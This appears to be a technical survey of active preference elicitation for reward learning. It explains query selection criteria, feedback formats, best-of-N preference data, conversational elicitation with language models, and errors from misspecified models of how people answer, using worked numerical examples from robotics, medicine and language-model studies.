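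In the bicycle example, f could be 1 if two rewards lead to the same choice between speed and clearance in the real building, and 0 otherwise. Before any questions, two rewards drawn at random agree half the time. An answer about bicycles leaves the expected agreement at 0.50. An answer about speed and clearance gives one preference a probability of 0.881, so the expected agreement rises to 0.881² + 0.119², or 0.79. This rule selects the useful question, about speed and clearance, even though it has the lower information gain.

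Information gain is a special case, in which f is the logarithm of w's probability after the answer. The average of this logarithm over the new posterior is minus the posterior's entropy, so maximising it minimises the remaining uncertainty about the weights. This fits the definition of f only loosely, because the logarithm depends on only one of the two rewards instead of comparing them.

Ellis and colleagues tested three measures. One is the log-likelihood measure, which compares how well each reward predicts choices made under the other. Another is based on EPIC distance. The third uses the probability with which a person would choose each trajectory from a fixed set, and compares these probabilities under the two rewards. In all three experiments, the program asked about one domain and then had to use the reward in another:

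| Experiment | Domain of the questions | Domain of use | What the program had to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 15 features with bell-shaped distributions | The same features, with ten of them now always close to −1 or 1 | 15 weights |
| Feeding a patient | A simulated Sawyer robot arm | A simulated Jaco arm | Where to hold the spoon |
| Writing quality | Reddit comments about pets' health | Reddit comments about philosophy | Weights on tone, readability and relevance |

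The new rules beat information gain in every experiment, by up to 85%. Each rule usually outperformed the others on the measure it was designed for. The exception was the writing task, where the log-likelihood rule eventually did best on both measures tested.

Simulated users answered all the questions, and about 95% of their answers matched their true rewards. The comparison also favored the new rules, because they could use examples from the second domain, which information gain could not use. The experiments show that these examples are valuable, but don't separate their effect from the effect of the choice of measure.

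The rule also has less theoretical support than its flexibility suggests. Choosing one question at a time has a guarantee only if the chosen measure has diminishing returns even when later questions depend on earlier answers. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that the field's common selection rules don't meet this condition.

### Aiming at a single decision

A medical example comes closer to separating the two effects. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) considers the choice between two drugs for Parkinson's disease. One drug may reduce a patient's tremor but worsen their memory, so the decision depends on how clinicians weigh 13 outcomes. A clinician sees two outcome profiles and picks the better one. The program then estimates, for each kind of patient, the probability that the first drug's result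 would be preferable to the second's. If this probability is above one half, the first drug is the better choice.

Their selection rule scores each question by how much its answer is expected to reveal about that probability, rather than about the clinician's whole reward function. A question with a very uncertain answer can still score zero if the answer is unrelated to which drug is better.

The experiment compared three rules for choosing questions, all using the same reward model. Standard information gain targets the whole reward function. The second rule targets the answers to individual comparisons between the two drugs' outcomes, and the new rule targets the average of those answers. These last two rules had the same information about the patients, so any difference between their results came from the target alone.

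The researchers simulated a clinician and made one drug better for some patients and worse for others. After 80 comparisons, treatment choices based on the new rule had a regret of 0.012, about a third of the regret under the second rule and a quarter of the regret under standard information gain. When the researchers doubled the difference between the drugs, the new rule's advantage in estimating the treatment effect grew. When the drugs had almost identical effects, all three rules did equally well. The advantage over the second rule had largely disappeared after 150 comparisons, so the choice of target matters most when the clinician has time for only a few dozen questions.

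*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) applies similar reasoning to choosing which language model should answer each prompt. When a prompt arrives, the program picks two models to compare, with probabilities that depend on the uncertainty about each pair. The measure of success is the final policy's regret, which is the average preference score lost by sending prompts to the recommended model instead of the best one. On three sets of real evaluation data, the method found the best models with significantly fewer comparisons than choosing pairs uniformly at random. It also corrects for some departures from the Bradley–Terry model, which matters because people's preferences between models can be circular.

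### D-optimal and G-optimal design

Statisticians have long chosen experiments by how precisely they determine a set of unknown numbers. Two of their criteria are common in work on language models. Both use the Fisher information I, which measures how sharply a set of questions determines the weights:

- A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of I. This minimises the volume of the region that probably contains the true weights.
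- A G-optimal design minimises the largest value of zᵀI⁻¹z, where z is the feature difference of a pair. This is the variance of the estimated reward difference for the pair the program knows least about.

Zhao and Jun object that both criteria consider only how wide the intervals are, and not whether they exclude zero.

For example, suppose a reward has two features, with true weights of 1 and 0.1, and there is one question about each feature, whose options differ by one unit of that feature. With 100 answers, a D-optimal design allocates 50 to each question. The 95% intervals are then typically about 0.4 to 1.6 for the first weight and −0.5 to 0.7 for the second. These intervals show that more of the first feature is better, but not whether more of the second is. A design meant to determine the signs of both weights would use about 99% of its answers on the second feature.

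Zhao and Jun's criterion produces this kind of split. It minimises the largest value of

standard error of the reward difference / size of the true reward difference

over all the pairs. The true differences are unknown, so their algorithm works in rounds. It starts with a G-optimal design to get a first estimate. In each later round, it drops the pairs whose estimated difference is above a threshold, halves the threshold, and designs new questions for the pairs that remain. These questions depend on earlier answers, which would invalidate the confidence bound that the proof relies on. At the end, the algorithm therefore asks all the questions from these rounds again and uses only the new answers for its final estimate, which roughly doubles the number of answers those rounds require.

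They prove that the main term in the number of answers needed is close to the minimum for any method that gets every pair right with high probability. How close it is depends on the largest reward difference within a pair. If no pair differs by more than 5, the term is within a factor of about 19 of the lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors.

### Remaining uncertainty

Zhao and Jun also propose a much simpler rule, which asks about the pair with the most remaining uncertainty. This is how far the pair's interval would have to shrink on each side before it no longer included zero:

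remaining uncertainty = half the interval's width − |estimated reward difference|

Three pairs show how it differs from two common alternatives:

| Pair | Interval for the reward difference | Estimate | Width | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 6 | 6 | −3 |
| 2 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −1 to 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

A rule that chooses the pair with the widest interval picks pair 1, although it is already clear which option is better. Uncertainty sampling, which chooses the pair with the estimate closest to zero, picks pair 2. The new rule picks pair 3, where the better option is unknown and there is still a lot to learn.

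The new rule can save many answers when a few pairs are much closer than the rest. Zhao and Jun analyse a case with d weights and a separate question for each. All the weights are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. A rule based on interval width asks all d questions about equally often until the hardest one is settled, and needs a number of answers proportional to d/ε². The new rule stops asking about a weight once the sign is clear, and needs a number proportional to d + 1/ε². With 100 weights and ε = 0.1, these expressions are 10,000 and 200. Constants and logarithms would make the actual numbers of answers much larger, but the ratio gives an idea of the difference. If all the weights were as small as ε, the new rule would save nothing, because every question would be hard.

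The rule was tested on Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons between helpful and harmless replies. A frozen language model supplied the features, so the program learned only the weights of a final linear layer. Over 50 runs, the new rule led to more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than five alternatives did. D-optimal design did well early and then levelled off, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and almost caught up. The formula for remaining uncertainty helps explain this, because its first term resembles the D-optimal criterion and its second is the criterion uncertainty sampling uses.

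Another test used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models rated the new rule's picks above those of every alternative at each of three budgets. The gain over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. Because the judges were also reward models, they may share faults with the model they were judging.

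A test on artificial data shows the danger of asking only about close calls. The test used 60 easy pairs that varied in many directions and 40 hard pairs that shared a single extra direction. Uncertainty sampling kept asking about the hard pairs and learned little about the other directions, so it left many of the easy pairs unsettled and did far worse than random questions. The algorithm that works in rounds settled the most pairs at both reported budgets, about 10,000 and 20,000 answers. Those budgets are very large for a reward with 15 weights, so a user teaching a robot at home couldn't settle every close pair this way.

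### Easy questions and close calls

Bıyık and colleagues recommend questions that people find easy, while Zhao and Jun recommend questions about near-ties, because their goals differ. Bıyık and colleagues want to learn the weights from as few answers as possible, so they look for pairs for which the plausible rewards give very different predictions and the person would answer reliably. Zhao and Jun want the reward to rank every pair correctly, including pairs that are almost equal. They criticise regret as a measure because it ignores the order of everything below the best option.

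The program can also be uncertain about the answer to a question that the person finds easy. Early in learning, the program's interval for the difference in reward between two options might run from −4 to 5 when the true difference is 4. The program can't predict the answer, but the person would choose the better option 98% of the time. Both kinds of advice then lead to the same question.

They diverge later, when the unsettled pairs really are close in reward. If the true difference is 0.1, the person chooses the better option only 52.5% of the time, and reducing the 95% margin of error to 0.1 takes about 1,500 answers to that one question. A robot that got the pair wrong would lose only 0.1 units of reward, so if it only has to act well, it is better to ask other questions. The effort may be worthwhile for a reward model that has to rank many similar replies, particularly if answers about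 one close pair also help to rank others.

The program can sometimes settle a near-tie between two trips by asking about another pair with a larger difference. If the features of two trips differ by (0.1, −0.1), their rewards are almost equal for everyone, so asking about them directly reveals very little. A pair that differs by (4, −4) tests the same trade-off and is much easier to tell apart. This works only if the reward is linear in the features and the program can show such trips.

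### Features that demonstrations leave open

Many robots learn first from demonstrations, which may teach some features well and others hardly at all. Someone guiding a robot arm that holds a cup of coffee might keep the cup upright every time but move it past a laptop at distances from 10 to 60 centimetres. These demonstrations could mean that the person doesn't care about the laptop or that they were too busy with the cup to think about it.

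In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use that variation to find the features in doubt. They simulate robots that pursue or ignore each feature and measure how much the feature varies in each case. They then compare these values with the variation in the person's demonstrations to find the set of features that the person most probably neglected. A language model removes features irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. The robot names the features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

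In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations that followed such an explanation improved the learned reward by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while demonstrations without an explanation made it worse by 0.018. Much of this difference arose because the program gave a feature more influence after naming it, on the assumption that the person had attended to it. When the researchers applied the same assumption to the unexplained demonstrations, the difference was no longer significant.

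In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues use the same diagnosis to choose comparisons instead of asking the person for more demonstrations. They still select questions by information gain, but they change the prior. The new prior keeps the information from the demonstrations about well-covered features, discards it for neglected features, and puts the weights of irrelevant features near zero. Most of the uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the selected questions are about them too.

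In simulations of a robot arm, this prior improved the reward of the chosen trajectories by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard information gain. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in a task with two neglected features. It also did better than a rule that kept the original prior and chose questions only to learn about the neglected features. Those were the right features to ask about, but the original prior was misleading about them, so the rule had to use some of its questions to correct it.

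The new prior also helped significantly in the study with 12 people, and the benefit was larger when the robot told them which feature to watch. But the researchers gave the program the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't test the diagnosis. In simulation, a wrong diagnosis did some harm at first, because the program discarded good information about a feature the person had taught well.

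Telling people what to watch also has a drawback. If they judge only the distance to the laptop, their answers don't show how much that distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright. In simulations with one neglected feature, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse, as the program gave that feature too much weight relative to the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the neglected feature becomes clearer, but they haven't tested when to do this. Some participants noticed the problem themselves. One wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest, and another preferred to balance all the features without being told where to look.

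## Kinds of question and what each reveals

Telling people which feature to watch changes how they answer a comparison. A program can also change the question itself by offering more than two options, letting the person call two options equal, asking for the reason behind a choice, or holding a conversation. Richer answers can carry more information, but they usually take more effort to give, and the program needs more assumptions about how people arrive at them.

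### Every answer as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* covers all these forms with one formula. It treats a person's answer as a choice from a set of options, and uses a grounding function g to translate each option into a trajectory:

P(choose c) = exp(β × R(g(c))) / (sum of exp(β × R(g(c′))) over all options c′)

In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories on the screen, so g doesn't need to convert them. With other kinds of feedback, someone has to work out the options. When a user presses the delivery robot's stop button, for example, the other option was to do nothing. Pressing the button stands for a trajectory in which the robot stays where it is, and doing nothing stands for the trajectory it was about to follow, so the program can treat the press as a comparison between the two.

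In a demonstration, the person chooses from a huge set of possible trajectories that nobody has to list, so one demonstration can reveal a lot. But the program has to guess what was in the set, and it may guess wrong. The same can happen with the stop button. If the user had looked away, they didn't choose to leave the button alone, and the program would mistake their inattention for approval.

The answer to a question with N possible answers carries at most log₂ N bits of information. A ranking of K options has K! possible answers, where K! is K × (K − 1) × … × 1, so it carries at most log₂(K!) bits.

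| Form of answer | Most information | Work for the person | New assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two | 1 bit | One judgement | None |
| Choose one of two, or "about equal" | 1.58 bits | One judgement | How small a difference people ignore |
| Five-step scale from "B much better" to "A much better" | 2.32 bits | One judgement, including its strength | How people turn strength into steps |
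| Choose the best of K | log₂ K (2 bits for four options) | K − 1 judgements, if made in pairs | The odds between two options don't depend on the others |
| Rank K options | log₂ K! (4.58 bits for four options) | Up to five judgements for four options | The same, at every place in the ranking |
| Name the feature that mattered most, out of k | log₂ k (2.81 bits for seven features) | Explaining a choice | People know their own reasons |

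A program can also use expected information to decide which kind of feedback to ask for. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* tests this on simulated grids with three features and 50 different true rewards. The best sequence started with demonstrations, which ruled out many candidate rewards at first but soon added little. It ended with comparisons, which worked more slowly but narrowed the reward further. The simulated people never made mistakes, but Ghosal and colleagues found that the better kind of feedback depends on how reliable people are.

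When people can choose how to give feedback, their choice is also informative. Someone who stops the robot instead of nudging it aside probably thinks a small correction wouldn't be enough.

### Several options and rankings

Because of mistakes, most answers fall far below these limits. Suppose the delivery robot can make a fast trip with features (4, 0), a careful one with (0, 4), or a steady one with (3, 3). Speed only, Clearance only and Balanced are again equally likely.

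| Question | Most information | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Fast or careful? | 1 bit | 0.58 bits |
| Which of the three is best? | 1.58 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Rank all three | 2.58 bits | 0.72 bits |

Adding the steady trip raises the limit but makes the answer slightly less informative. Someone who cares only about speed values the steady trip at 3 and the fast one at 4, so they choose the steady trip 27% of the time. Someone who cares only about clearance chooses it equally often, so the program can't tell these two people apart when they choose the steady trip.

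The figure for the ranking comes from the Plackett–Luce model, in which a person picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on. Ranking the three trips reveals the most but can take three pairwise judgements. Two answers to "fast or careful?" would give 0.86 bits if the person makes a fresh judgement each time. Rankings may be worth the effort when there are more features to learn.

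A program can split a ranking of four options into six pairs, but it would be too confident in its estimate if it treated them as six independent answers. Six independent answers could carry up to 6 bits, while the ranking carries at most 4.58.

### "About equal" and answers on a scale

In a two-way choice, people who see no difference have to guess. Bıyık and colleagues let some of their simulated users answer "about equal" instead. A common model for this answer assumes that the person perceives the difference in reward, d = R(A) − R(B), with some random error. They name a winner only if the perceived difference is larger than a threshold δ:

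P(A) = σ(d − δ)

P(B) = σ(−d − δ)

P(about equal) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

When δ is zero, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose δ = 1 in the delivery robot's first query, where the feature difference is (2, −2). Someone who cares only about speed answers "A" 73% of the time, "about equal" 22% and "B" 5%. A Balanced user answers "about equal" 46% of the time. Adding this third option raises the expected information from 0.32 to 0.39 bits. An "about equal" answer raises the probability of Balanced from 0.33 to 0.51, whereas neither answer could change it in the two-way version.

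The program needs a value for δ, which probably differs between people. Someone may also answer "about equal" because they weren't paying attention or couldn't decide, and the formula would treat this as indifference.

A scale asks how much better one option is. The same model works with more thresholds. If an answer covers perceived differences from a to b, its probability is

σ(b − d) − σ(a − d)

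With five steps and thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3, the query gives 0.41 bits, hardly more than the 0.39 bits from three possible answers, because random error makes it hard to tell "slightly better" from "much better". The extra steps would add more information if people judged more consistently. People also use scales differently, as they do scores, so a program that gives everyone the same thresholds will misjudge how strongly some of them feel.

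### Asking which feature mattered

A comparison shows which option a person prefers but not why. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, add a second question: which feature was most responsible for the preference? They assume that people tend to name a feature that has a large weight and differs a lot between the two trajectories:

P(name feature f) = exp(β_F × w_f × |φ_f(A) − φ_f(B)|) / (sum of the same expression over all features)

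Here β_F measures how reliably people identify the feature. The formula works only for positive weights, because a feature that the person strongly dislikes has a large negative weight, which makes it the least likely to be named. Using the weight's absolute value would fix this.

The second question is most useful when the comparison is uninformative. For example, if the delivery robot's trip A is two units better than trip B on both speed and clearance, the choice gives only 0.01 bits of information. With β_F = 1, asking which feature mattered gives 0.32 bits, since someone who cares only about speed will name speed 88% of the time.

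Basu and colleagues treat the choice and the reason as independent given the person's weights. This lets the program learn from the reason even if the choice was a mistake. But misreading the scene could lead a person to get both answers wrong, and the program would then count one error as two pieces of evidence.

In a pilot study, people also answered the comparisons more reliably when they had to give a reason. The estimated rationality parameter was 5.65 with the second question and 1.6 without it. For two options whose rewards differ by 0.5, that would mean choosing the better one 94% of the time instead of 69%. People may have been more reliable because the program favoured pairs that differed in only a few features when it selected queries. Greater reliability can't fully explain the method's success, because in driving simulations with seven features, the second question made learning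 faster even when the simulated users never made mistakes.

In the main study, ten students answered 20 ordinary comparisons and 20 comparisons with an added feature question, and a reward was learned from each set. In ten new scenes, each student then chose between driving based on one reward and driving based on the other. They preferred the reward learned with feature questions 74% of the time. They also tended to agree that explaining their choices helped them compare. Because the feature question doubled the number of answers, the study doesn't show which method is more informative per minute.

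People don't always know why they prefer something, so Basu and colleagues also let them skip the second question. In simulations with one true reward, allowing skips raised the average probability that the program assigned to the true weights from 0.012 to 0.016. But the probability fell to 0.003 when the program accounted for likely skips in choosing its questions. The researchers suspect that volume removal, their rule for selecting questions, caused the drop.

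### Choosing between reward functions

The options can also be reward functions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is designing a program that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the program's reward until it picks the best flight on a list, a $7 nonstop. The program never wrongly picked an overnight flight from that list, so she forgets to penalise overnight flights, and the program buys one from the next list.

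Alice's final reward reveals only that she likes the $7 flight best. To learn more, the program shows her a small set of reward functions and the behaviour each one produces, and asks her to pick one. For example, one reward might lead to a $6 overnight flight and another to an $8 daytime flight. If Alice picks the second and the flights are otherwise alike, avoiding the overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her. She would not have revealed this by choosing from the full list, because neither flight is her favourite.

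The program doesn't take the reward she picks as her true reward. It assumes only that the behaviour this reward produces is good in the environment she is looking at:

P(pick w | true reward R) ∝ exp(β × average R of the behaviour that w produces)

After the person answers, Bayes' rule updates the probability that each possible reward is the true one. A person who never errs can reveal only which reward produces the best behaviour when choosing from a large set, but can reveal how all the behaviours rank when comparing enough pairs.

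Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on flight shopping and on a grid where a robot must approach some objects and avoid others. Each task had 20 features. On the first question, the program learned more from a large set of rewards than from a small one. But after as few as five questions, small sets led to lower regret in new environments than repeatedly offering the full set. Choosing the sets by information gain did better still.

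Picking between rewards that differ in many weights may be hard, so another version lets the designer adjust one to three weights, as if with sliders, while the program fixes the rest. This version worked well even with one adjustable weight.

In another test, the true reward included interactions between features, but the designers could choose only from weighted sums. The program could still learn the interactions because it drew its conclusions from the behaviour, not the weights. When it wrongly assumed the true reward was a weighted sum, it became confident but had high regret in new environments.

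All the designers in these tests were simulated, and they answered questions about large sets as reliably as questions about small ones. The method also can't learn the weight of a feature that never appears in the environment the designer sees.

### Behaviour that nobody has seen

A program can get around missing features by inventing situations. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues) gives the example of a train that can stay on its track or divert to another. In the training data, either one of the tracks is empty or the current track has fewer people than the other. A consequentialist, who wants to minimise the number of people harmed, and a deontologist, who objects to actively harming someone, make the same choices in all these cases. They disagree only when the current track has more people than the other and the other isn't empty.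 One question about this rare case could therefore separate two reward functions that no amount of ordinary data would.

Their method first trains a model of the environment on recorded behaviour. It then searches for an imagined trajectory τ that maximises

usefulness(τ) + λ × log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the model's estimate of how probable the trajectory is. A high λ keeps the trajectory realistic, while a low one allows stranger and possibly more informative situations. The program produces four kinds of trajectory:

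- ones on which several reward networks disagree
- ones with a high predicted reward, to catch behaviour that the networks wrongly approve of
- ones with a low predicted reward, to check what counts as unsafe
- ones unlike anything the person has labelled

The person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap in training but close to it in testing. Reward models learned from questions about only training-environment trajectories detected none of the unsafe states, and agents using them failed 75% of the time. When the questions covered imagined trajectories, the reward model detected every unsafe state and the agent never entered one.

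All the labels came from simulated users, who could judge any image or position instantly, whereas a real person might not understand an unrealistic scene. The best value of λ also varied between tasks, from low for navigation to the highest possible for a car-racing game. Finally, the model of the environment needs training data about danger. Reddy and colleagues trained it mostly on random behaviour, which would be dangerous on a real road, though they suggest that records of past failures could be used instead.

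Hospitals often have records of past treatment but can't experiment on patients. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this setting that trains a model on the records and uses it to simulate new trajectories. The method works out a good policy under each plausible reward, simulates the results, and asks for a comparison of the two trajectories where the answer is hardest to predict. It avoids policies that lead to situations the records hardly cover, because the model's predictions there are unreliable.

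In a simulation of sepsis treatment, this took 225 comparisons to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. Choosing the most uncertain pairs from the records took 642. A method that could try its policies in the simulated hospital itself took only 75, which shows how many more comparisons an imperfect model requires. Answers about the reward can't correct the model's errors. If those errors alone reduce the reward by ε_T and the target is a loss of at most ε, the number of answers needed grows in proportion to 1/(ε − ε_T)². With a target of 20, a model whose errors reduce the reward by 10 requires about four times as many answers as a perfect model.

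### Picking the best of N replies

Developers of language models often produce N replies to a prompt, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with one of the others as the rejected reply. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what reward the Bradley–Terry model learns from such pairs. The simplest case assumes a judge who never errs and a rejected reply drawn separately at random. The learned reward for a reply y is then

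log(probability that y is the best of N / probability of drawing y) + constant

If no single reply is common, this is approximately (N − 1) × log F(y) + constant, where F(y) is the share of replies that are no better than y.

The learned reward ranks replies correctly, but its size depends only on their percentiles and on N. With N = 2, a reply at the 90th percentile gets a reward 0.69 higher than one at the 45th. With N = 16, the gap is 10.4, although people's preferences are the same. For either N, the gap between replies at the 2nd and 1st percentiles is just as large, even if people barely notice the difference. A developer therefore can't use this reward to decide whether a likely small improvement is worth a small risk of a terrible reply.

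In practice, the rejected reply comes from the same N replies as the chosen one, and is either a random one or the worst. The better reply then wins every time, so the rewards have no best fit unless they are limited. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the rewards have a fixed limit, the result approaches that of separately drawn replies as N grows.

The choice of N involves a trade-off between margin and connectivity. The margin is the gap in learned reward between two replies, and it grows roughly in proportion to N. A larger margin means that a bigger estimation error is needed to reverse their order. Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover the comparisons that matter later:

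connectivity = lowest value of E_train[(Δf − Δg)²] / E_use[(Δf − Δg)²]

Here f and g are any two candidate rewards, and Δf is the difference between the rewards f gives to the two replies in a pair. When connectivity is low, two rewards can agree on almost all the training pairs and still disagree strongly in use. Raising N lowers connectivity because nearly every pair then includes one of the best replies, and middling replies are rarely compared with each other.

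On artificial data, a large N worked best when there were few pairs, and a small N worked best when there were many. With about 131,000 pairs, N = 2 was up to ten percentage points more accurate than N = 8. On real prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The preferences in this test came from a reward model, so the test doesn't show the effect of human mistakes.

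Finding the best of N replies by pairwise comparison takes N − 1 comparisons, or 15 for N = 16. Pukdee and colleagues count only log₂ N, which is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, and they recommend a large N when human labels are scarce partly because of this count. With pairwise comparison, the 2,048 pairs at N = 16 would take 30,720 judgements, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs at N = 2. A large N saves labour only when people can spot the best option quickly, as they might with a page of images.

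Developers can also change which replies they sample. Adding replies whose quality lies between that of two others increases the margin between those two. In a test on safety data, adding more low-scoring replies improved accuracy, while more high-scoring ones substantially reduced it. The low-scoring replies probably helped because they filled the gap between harmful and acceptable ones.

### Open-ended questions

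All these methods need someone to decide the possible answers in advance. A language model can instead write its own questions and accept any reply. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 question people for five minutes and then predict their judgements. They tried yes-or-no questions, invented examples for the person to judge, and open questions such as "What hobbies do you enjoy, and why?"

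The study had 388 participants and three subjects: which news articles a person would like, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses are valid. Within each subject, everyone answered the same test questions, and the researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 assigned to each person's actual answers. For articles and email addresses, open questions led to better predictions than having people write their own instructions. For the moral question, the two methods did about equally well. People generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing instructions, and often less so.

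Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, use a conversation to help people work out what they want. Their system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, shows the person a varied set of trajectories and asks for comments. A language model then guesses which features the person is using, suggests others, and asks whether they matter. Next, the system asks about the trajectory the model is least sure how to judge. The language model judges each new trajectory by reading the whole conversation, so there is no separate reward function.

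In one study, 21 people taught the system what they meant by respectful behaviour in a simulated orchard. The system's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, was 68%, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective discussion. In another study, nine people judged dilemmas for a self-driving car, and the accuracy was 65% with the discussion and 53% without it.

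Ordinary labels were a strong alternative to conversation in the driving study. A small neural network trained on 30 labels from each person reached 79%. At the participants' average pace, giving 30 labels would take about seven minutes, while the conversation took 18. In the orchard study, 30 labels gave only 59%. People's ideas of respect varied widely, drawing on 12 different features, and some depended on the order of events. Conversation may therefore be more useful for concepts that are hard to express as a few measured features.

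The error of a reward learned this way is much harder to estimate. Updating a posterior requires the probability of the person's answer under each possible reward. When the answer is a sentence, calculating that probability requires knowing what else the person might have said and which behaviour each sentence stands for. "Don't go into the water" is compatible with a robot that never moves, but someone who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so. Neither system calculates such probabilities. GPT-4 outputs an estimate of the probability that a person will say yes, and Blair and colleagues' system uses the probabilities the language model gives to the words "respectful" and "disrespectful". Neither kind of number is guaranteed to be calibrated, and both may reflect the model's assumptions about people in general more than anything this person said.

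The conversation can also change the views it is meant to measure. Several participants told Blair and colleagues that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Li and colleagues found that people who had talked with GPT-4 answered yes about as often as people who hadn't, but individual changes could cancel out in such averages. If people's views do change, a test given afterwards measures agreement with the new views.

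Fresh answers still give an estimate of accuracy that needs no response model, but a precise estimate takes time. Blair and colleagues tested each person's learned reward on 20 scenarios, so an accuracy of 65% for one person has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Reducing that margin to five points would take about 350 labels, or 83 minutes at the pace of the driving study.

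## Errors from a wrong model of how people answer

A program needs a model of how people respond to turn their answers into a posterior, though not to test the result on fresh answers. The usual model assumes that people judge by the features in the reward, consider every option and make mistakes at random. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even to make mistakes exactly as the model describes, a person would have to estimate the reward of every option perfectly.

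### A narrow posterior around the wrong weight

Suppose a user of the delivery robot gains 1 point of reward for each unit of speed and loses 1.5 points for each unit of noise. The program measures speed but not noise. In every question, one trip is 2 units faster and 2 units noisier than the other. The faster trip is therefore worth 1 point less to the user (2 − 3 = −1), who chooses it 27% of the time. The program fits these choices with a weight of −0.5 on speed, because σ(−0.5 × 2) is 0.27. The negative weight implies that the user dislikes speed.

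| Answers | Typical 95% interval for the weight on speed |
|---|---|
| 25 | −0.94 to −0.06 |
| 100 | −0.72 to −0.28 |
| 1,000 | −0.57 to −0.43 |

The true weight is 1. More answers make the program more certain and leave the error where it was.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why. It proves that when the response model is right, each answer shifts the odds towards the true weights on average, by an amount that depends on how far the other candidate's predictions are from the real answer frequencies. When no candidate describes the person, the same arithmetic shifts the odds towards whichever one predicts the answers best. Here a typical answer multiplies the odds of −0.5 against 1 by about 2.7, so ten answers put them above 20,000 to 1.

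The wrong weight perfectly predicts the answers to new questions of the same kind. It causes harm when someone gives the robot silent wheels. Given a choice between a trip at speed 10 and one at speed 2, the robot then picks the slower trip, which earns 8 points less true reward.

If noise had varied independently of speed, the faster trip would have been the quieter one in half the questions. The user would then have chosen the faster trip 63% of the time, and the program would have estimated a weight of 0.27, which is too small but has the right sign. Varied questions can therefore reduce this error even when nobody has thought of the missing feature.

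*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same problem in language models and treats the learned reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature. It constructs a case where the reward looks predictive in the training data, but training on it lowers the share of acceptable replies.

### Do people add up rewards or judge decisions?

People often compare short clips of behaviour instead of whole trajectories. The usual model assumes that they add up the reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2023), propose that people instead judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. When chance plays no part, this is

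shortfall = best total from the start − (reward in the clip + best total from where it ends)

They call this quantity regret, but it concerns the behaviour in a clip, not the loss from acting on a wrong reward.

Suppose a van loses 1 point per step and starts five steps from its destination. In one two-step clip it ends three steps away, and in another it ends seven steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward rule predicts an even split. The shortfalls are 0 and 4, because in the second clip the van wastes two steps and then needs two more to return to its starting point. The shortfall rule therefore predicts that 98% of answers will favour the first clip.

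Knox and colleagues tested the two rules with a van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and there were small penalties and bonuses along the way. Participants recruited online learned these values as dollar amounts, practised driving, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

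The shortfall rule predicted the answers better than summed reward did. Its cross-entropy loss on held-out answers was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the actual answer. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more.

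The researchers then learned a reward under each rule and calculated the best driving policy for that reward. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, the shortfall rule led to near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 or more, both rules always led to near-optimal driving, though the shortfall rule's results were usually slightly better.

That comparison favored the summed-reward model, because the researchers had collected extra pairs to help it. Without those pairs, the model produced worse driving than choosing actions at random. Comparing clips of equal length can't detect a constant added to the reward for every step. But adding 2 points per step turns a penalty of 1 into a gain of 1, and a van with that reward will avoid its destination forever. The extra pairs included clips that ended early, which makes the added constant detectable.

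The evidence comes from one small game with an assigned reward. The shortfall rule also assumes that people recognise good decisions, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. When two complete trajectories start in the same place and outcomes don't depend on chance, both rules make the same predictions, so a designer who can show such trajectories doesn't have to choose between the rules.

### Changing how people answer

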